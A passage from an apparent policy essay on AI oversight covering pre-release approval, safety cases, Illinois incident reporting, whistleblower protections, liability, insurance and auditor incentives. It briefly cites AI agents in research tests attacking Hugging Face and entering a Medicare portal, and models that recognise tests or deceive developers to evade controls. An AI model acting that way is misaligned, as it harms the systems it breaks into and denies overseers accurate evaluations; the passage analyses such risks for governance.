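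after a thorough audit: 0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = about 0.97

If a reader sees only the word "audited" and assumes the audit was thorough when it was brief, her surplus trust will be about 0.11. Publishing the audit's level would correct her if she knows what the level means. Otherwise, she will treat "level 2" as just another sign of status.

### Approval before training and release

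In 1937, an American drug company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar rule for the most capable AI models. It would work as follows:

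1. A developer that plans to train a model above some threshold of computing power applies for permission. It describes the model, how capable it expects the model to become, and its safety and security measures.
2. While the developer trains the model under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the regulator verifies the experiments and checks the results against the requirements.
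4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a permit that states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

This would replace the developer's most important claim, that its model is safe enough to release. If a regulator had set Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, Anthropic could not have redefined it alone. Requiring permission before training would also address dangers that a check at release would miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were running in OpenAI's own tests and research, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

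However, *Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft, which is a worrying model. It defends this choice by noting that American commercial aviation has had only two fatalities since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia on 737 MAX aeroplanes that the FAA had certified. If an AI regulator lets developers design the experiments and lacks the staff to question them, it may end up trusting developers as the FAA trusted Boeing.

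*Certified Safe* itself lists harder problems. Nobody yet knows how to write requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or how to build reliable experiments to test every requirement. Testing is even harder if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Companies could also secretly break the rule by using an unapproved model internally.

Approval also takes time. The 1938 law gave the drug regulator 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress later extended this to 180. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a 180-day review of Opus 5 would have lasted well past the release of Opus 5.5. Delay may be worth it when the possible loss is catastrophic. But a slow regulator also delays models that are safer than those already in use, and nobody may notice the loss to the public, as when a regulator wrongly refuses a boiler.

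### Published safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives other people reasoning they can challenge, whereas a bare conclusion such as "the risk is low" gives them little to examine. Anthropic's August risk report resembles a safety case, and METR's reviewers could criticise its argument about misalignment because the report set that argument out.

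A safety case can fail if its writers begin with the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They had surplus trust in the aircraft, and writing the safety case did not reduce it.

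A regulator could reduce surplus trust in a developer's safety case by paying outside critics to write the strongest argument that the model is unsafe. The developer would then have to answer objections it had not chosen. The critics would need the same access as the developer, because otherwise they would not know which tests the safety case leaves out.

### Reporting incidents

When a developer reports no accidents, outsiders currently cannot tell whether it had none or didn't disclose them. Mandatory reporting is meant to make a lack of reports more informative. Disclosure can also be slow, as when OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Under the Illinois act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

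But the Illinois rule might not have covered that breach. The act counts an incident as critical if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury because a developer lost control of a model or its internal parameters. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the breach, and perhaps that the Hugging Face attack did not count either. If the definition might exclude two of the year's best-known incidents, the absence of a report will still be weak evidence that a developer has had no serious incident.

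The reports are also exempt from freedom of information requests. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting by January 2029. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, and it protects details that could help an attacker, but it also means the public must trust officials to notice a pattern. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where airlines must report accidents to an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. That system is valuable partly because the investigator publishes what went wrong.

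The act also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Officials would learn about a model before its release, but only from the developer's account.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Four Boeing representatives knew about the worst simulator result, and apparently none told the FAA. Whistleblower laws aim to make such silence less likely, so that outsiders don't have to rely on a company's implicit claim that nobody inside has serious doubts.

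Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting process, give employees who report concerns monthly updates and summarise the reports for directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also use the attorney general's hotline. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage banned retaliation against employees, and contracts that prevent them from disclosing information, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a specific and substantial danger or had broken the act.

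Even modest protection for employees who speak up can matter when several of them know the same thing. If each of four employees has a 10 per cent chance of speaking up and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent. If protection raises each person's chance to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks up rises to 76 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, since colleagues rarely decide independently.

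These special protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Anonymity is also weak when few people know a secret. If only four people have seen a result, a manager who reads a report about it will have few people to suspect.

### Liability and insurance

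A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find out whether its models are dangerous. A court can also make it produce documents it would never have published, which can be used to test its claim that it took reasonable care. But the court acts after the harm and cannot recover more than the company has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of what the victims lose, so they may take more risk than if they bore the whole loss.

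In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and victims cannot sue under it. The bill, before its final passage, capped fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI was spending about $1 million every two days to search its records for misbehaviour.

An early version of SB 813 instead rewarded developers who had a private body certify their models. If they were sued, the court would presume they had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "powerful affirmative defense". It would have given developers a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Even a badly done certification would have made it harder for someone harmed by the model to win in court. Lawmakers left the presumption out of the final version.

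An insurer has better incentives than an auditor who collects a flat fee and bears no penalty for being wrong. The insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger, so it has a reason to inspect the developer before setting a price. Alfano and Huijts say that one person vouches for another when he makes himself accountable for the other's failures. An insurer vouches for a developer in this sense, but such an auditor does not.

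However, insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. They can also run out of money, and they can exclude catastrophes from a policy without saying how likely they are. Compulsory insurance could still improve how developers handle smaller and more frequent harms, such as their AI agents breaking into computer systems.

### Trusting the auditor instead

These designs require people to trust someone new. Most people know as little about AI auditors as about AI developers. If they believe an audit because the auditor is called independent, they have moved their status trust from the developer to the auditor, and their surplus trust may be as large as before.

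The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known version of this worry in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread from company accounts through much of public life without good evidence that it worked. Auditors often check an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, so such audits can reassure people whether or not the organisation does its job well. Illinois's audit could easily become this kind of ritual. A developer could keep perfect records of a safety evaluation, have a committee approve them, and pass its audit even if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

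In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill adds that audits can damage the work they measure. Officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, and people then work to improve the indicators. If officials judge a school by its exam results, the school has a reason to pick an easier exam, even if the syllabus is worse. A developer that shortened its list of promises before an audit would be doing the same thing. Record-keeping also takes up time that doctors, teachers and police officers could have spent on their work.

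O'Neill recommends "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. She also thinks the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. To place trust well, people need information they can trace to a source and check. Publishing more can make this harder, because people may write blandly or evasively when they know that everything they write will become public.

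Her evidence that audits failed is weaker. She points out that the public reported growing mistrust in the same years that audits multiplied, but she also argues that polls are a poor guide to whom people really trust. And if the aim is well-placed trust, an audit that exposes a bad hospital should lower trust in it. She could fairly reply that she is judging audits by their supporters' promise to restore public trust, but this leaves open whether audits helped people place their trust better. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that well-designed audits at least produce more accurate information.

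O'Neill accepts that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, since every guarantee depends on trust at some point. But people can still gain by trusting someone they can better assess. An ordinary reader who can't judge whether a model could help design a virus can still understand who paid the auditor, how long the auditor had and whether the company could edit the findings. Illinois requires audit reports to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw. If developers do not redact too much of this, journalists and researchers will be able to judge an auditor by more than her title.

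Alfano and Huijts add that trusting someone through an intermediary requires trusting the intermediary's judgement about who is trustworthy in that particular field. A firm that has audited bank accounts well for decades has earned trust in its audits of bank accounts. If it put its name on a report about virology tests, readers who trusted the report because of the name would again be relying on status instead of evidence.

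### Re-checks, rival auditors and penalties

Someone can also check the auditor. Let g be what an auditor gains by giving a false assurance, r the chance that someone re-checks her work, d the chance that the re-check finds the falsehood, and F the penalty. If she cares only about money, lying doesn't pay when

r × d × F > g, or F > g/(rd)

Suppose an auditor could secure a $2 million contract by giving a false assurance, a regulator re-checks one audit in five, and a re-check exposes half of false assurances. To deter the auditor, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million/(0.2 × 0.5), or $20 million. A small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying that much, and raising the fine beyond what it could pay would not deter it further. Checking more often would help. This should be easier in Illinois than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants to cover, because few companies are large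 enough to fall under the Illinois act. If the state re-checked part of every audit and still exposed half of the false assurances, a penalty above $4 million would be enough.

Penalties deter lies better than honest mistakes, because an auditor who sincerely overlooks a danger doesn't expect to be penalised. Heavy penalties may also lead auditors to protect themselves by filling their reports with qualifications, much as O'Neill fears that doctors protect themselves by practising defensive medicine. A penalty for false assurance should therefore depend on whether the auditor did the work she claimed, not only on whether something later went wrong.

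Rival auditors could catch mistakes as well as lies. If two auditors work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent. If both use the same test records and tools from the developer, that chance could be close to 30 per cent, because the second audit, like a copied endorsement, would add little new information. A regulator that pays for a second audit should therefore choose a team with its own tests, and could reward it for finding faults the first team missed.

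### What outside checks cost

Every team with access to an unreleased model could leak it. If each of five teams independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 5 per cent. Illinois's limits on copying and note-taking reduce this risk but make the auditor's work harder. Giving fewer teams better access may be safer than giving many teams limited access, although fewer rival teams could then correct one another.

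Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the developer removed a passage because it would help someone make a weapon or because it was embarrassing. Officials with security clearance could read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Readers would have to trust those officials, but unlike the developer, the officials would not be judging redactions that might hide their own mistakes.

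An audit can also make people less safe if they stop doing other checks. Suppose a regulator's own inspections catch 50 per cent of serious failures and an audit catches 40 per cent. If the two are independent, they catch 1 − 0.50 × 0.60, or 70 per cent, between them. If the regulator sees a clean audit and cancels its inspections, the audit alone catches only 40 per cent, though the regulator probably feels more confident.

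### Which designs have evidence behind them

No one has tested any of these designs on AI developers in a controlled trial. Some have a track record in other industries, and others are still only proposals.

| Design | Evidence from elsewhere | Position for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that the developer neither arranges nor pays for, with re-checks | A randomised trial on pollution in Gujarat | Illinois lets developers choose and pay |
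| Embedded evaluators | Boeing's insiders saw problems but did not pass them on | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged them |
| Certificates for products | Long use for buildings and data security | Proposed, with a voluntary scheme for verifiers in California |
| Levels of assurance for audits | None from a trial | Proposed |
| Approval before release | Long use for drugs and aircraft, with serious failures | Proposed |
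| Safety cases | Long use in aviation and other industries, with failures such as the Nimrod | Some developers publish similar arguments |
| Incident reporting | Long use in aviation | Illinois requires it, with a narrow definition |
| Whistleblower protection | Boeing shows the need but not whether the remedy works | Illinois protects some employees |
| Insurance against catastrophe | Little, because such losses are rare | Proposed |

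A design's long use is weaker evidence that it works than a trial is, because drugs and flying became safer for many reasons at once. The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence for any of these designs, but it concerned measurements that a second person could repeat in a few days. Its lessons apply best to factual questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described and reported the scores correctly. A regulator could adopt the Gujarat reforms for those questions without waiting for a new science of AI safety. Re-running an evaluation would not show whether it could have detected the danger. To find that out, regulators would need people who can design better tests and employees who are free to say when the existing ones are poor.
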